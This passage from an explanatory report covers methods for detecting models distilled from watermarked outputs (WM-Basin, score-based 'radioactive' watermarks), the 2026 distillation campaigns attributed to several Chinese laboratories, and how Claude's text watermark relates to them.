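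This test is much more sensitive than examining the surrogate's output, because it uses the exact token sequences the surrogate learned from. But the owner needs to know which texts the copier used and to run the surrogate on them token by token. That is realistic only if the copier publishes the surrogate's parameters and the owner has kept the answers sent to suspicious accounts. Otherwise the owner can test only the text the surrogate generates.

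Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, try to recover more from the text. They belong to the same group at Meta, and their method, WM-Basin, looks at how a text would change a model trained on it, without counting the favoured tokens:

1. The owner collects the surrogate's answers to 1,900 maths prompts. A small, unmarked language model serves as a probe. For each answer, the owner calculates which change to the probe's parameters would make it more likely, and then averages these changes into one direction.
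2. The owner does the same with the source model's answers under the real key, and under 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
3. From all these directions, the owner removes the 100 main ways in which unmarked models differ from each other, since these mostly reflect the task and the style of the answers.
4. The owner ranks the keys by how closely their directions match the surrogate's.

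If the watermark has left no trace, the real key is equally likely to have any rank. The p-value is therefore that key's rank divided by 1,000, so a rank of 1 gives 0.001.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 surrogates with 24 architectures and compared their method with the 2024 test by Sander and colleagues, which looks for an excess of favoured tokens in the surrogate's text. These are the shares of surrogates that each method identified at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The windows apparently count only preceding tokens, as in TextSeal.

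| Window | WM-Basin | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Most of the surrogates that WM-Basin missed had failed to learn the task, so an owner has little reason to pursue them. The researchers then kept one 3-billion-parameter surrogate and varied other conditions. The next table uses a window of 3 and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Condition | WM-Basin | Earlier test |
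|---|---|---|
| TextSeal, source model at temperature 1.0 | 99% | 9% |
| TextSeal, temperature 0.7 | 93% | 2% |
| TextSeal, temperature 0.5 | 51% | 2% |
| SynthID-Text | 96% | 8% |
| Green list | 68% | 2% |
| TextSeal, same kind of maths with a different system prompt | 83% | 12% |
| TextSeal, grade-school maths | 10% | 3% |
| TextSeal, programming questions | 4% | 2% |

A lower temperature makes the source model choose its most likely tokens more often, so the watermark can influence fewer choices. The last rows show that the owner has to question the surrogate on roughly the same topics the copier used to distil it. A surrogate distilled on advanced maths problems showed almost no sign of the watermark when asked about programming.

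The share of watermarked text in the training data matters even more. WM-Basin did no better than chance when at most 10% of the solutions carried the watermark, but its detection rate passed 90% once three-quarters of them were watermarked. It flagged none of the 50 control surrogates trained only on unmarked solutions.

Chang and colleagues argue that further training rarely removes the mark from the surrogate's parameters. Their results support this for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. WM-Basin still identified every surrogate after this training, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Further training on unmarked example answers had a much larger effect. With a window of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, WM-Basin identified only 1% of surrogates after training on general reasoning texts, while the earlier test identified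 15%. The test on the surrogate's own training texts still identified 82%, so the mark had stayed in most of these models but barely showed in their output.

Some other defences try to make the surrogate perform worse instead of making it identifiable. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that several of these defences stop working once the copier also trains the surrogate with reinforcement learning.

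### Marking a score

A copier can also train a surrogate without using any of the source model's text. The surrogate writes its own answers, the source model grades them, and the copier uses the grades for reinforcement learning. The source model returns only numbers, so a text watermark can't be applied to its output.

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the watermark in the scores a grader gives to answers. The owner registers a few preferences between equally acceptable alternatives, such as two styles of quotation marks in code, or solving a geometry problem with or without coordinates. If an answer is good enough and uses the registered alternative, the grader adds 5% of the scale to its score, and if it uses the other one, the grader subtracts 5%. On a scale of 100, two answers that each deserve 80 would get 85 and 75. Two answers that differ by more than ten points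 in quality keep their order.

Such small changes can have a large effect because the training method subtracts the average score for that question from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers all deserve 80, but the grader gives two of them 85 and the other two 75, their scores become $+1$ and $-1$, the same as if two answers had been right and two wrong.

With one registered preference, surrogates trained on marked grades chose the owner's alternative 6 to 65 percentage points more often than surrogates trained on unmarked grades. With four preferences at once, the difference was 8 to 15 points across nine combinations of surrogate and grader. Accuracy on the tasks hardly changed, and in the single-preference tests marking lowered it by at most 0.3 points. In a detection test at a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, Li and colleagues flagged all eight marked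 surrogates and none of 40 unmarked models.

Some independent models will share the owner's preferences by chance. Li and colleagues therefore compare a suspect model with a fixed pool of models trained without the marked grades, so the false alarm rate is only as reliable as that pool. Honest customers also receive the marked grades, and their models acquire the same preferences.

### The campaigns of 2026

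In February 2026 Anthropic gave details of the three campaigns behind the 16 million exchanges and roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it had found:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
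| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by AI agents |

The grading tasks made Claude provide scores for reinforcement learning, which is the situation that Li and colleagues address.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the laboratories using internet addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from partner companies. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. All of this evidence concerns how the customers behaved. Anthropic also uses the term "behavioral fingerprinting" to mean recognising suspicious patterns in requests, not identifying a finished surrogate.

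The US agencies' advisory followed on September 8. In it, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies' description of the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The advisory's official title, as given in the NSA's notice, includes the phrase "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns".

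None of these accounts cites a watermark as evidence of distillation, and the studies of inheritance above don't report a public case in which one served as evidence. Claude's current text watermark is very unlikely to have provided such evidence in the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, because the company didn't announce the watermark until August.

### Watermarks already in use

According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company adopted the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide because it can't yet reliably limit the watermark to one region. The commitment covers models launched in the EU from August 2, 2026, with older models due to follow, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. About 190 organisations,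 including several other large developers, have signed the EU's code of practice on marking, so much of the text that copiers collect will probably carry some watermark.

The watermark is meant to show readers where a text came from, and detecting surrogates would be a side effect. It is uncertain how well this would work for Claude, because Anthropic says that the choice of each word depends on the key and "a few words that come before" but doesn't say how many. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, SynthID-Text was undetectable in the surrogate's text even when it used only two preceding tokens. Chang and colleagues detected it in 96% of surrogates with a window of three, but under favourable conditions, since all the training solutions were watermarked and the questions were of the right kind.

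The campaigns also focused on material that carries little of the watermark. Anthropic notes that the watermark is sparser in code and factual passages, where often only one word is correct, and all three laboratories targeted coding or reasoning. A laboratory may also mix Claude's answers with much more text from elsewhere, and WM-Basin found no trace of the watermark when the watermarked share was 10% or less. If the other text comes from GPT or Gemini, it may carry its own watermarks. Pan and colleagues observed that watermarks from several source models can collide in one surrogate, which makes them harder to trace.

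A positive result would show that a model had learned from watermarked text, but not how its developer obtained that text. Claude's watermark doesn't identify the customer, and people publish Claude's answers on web pages that other developers may collect. Anthropic would still need account records like those it used in February to show that a particular laboratory had queried Claude in breach of its terms.
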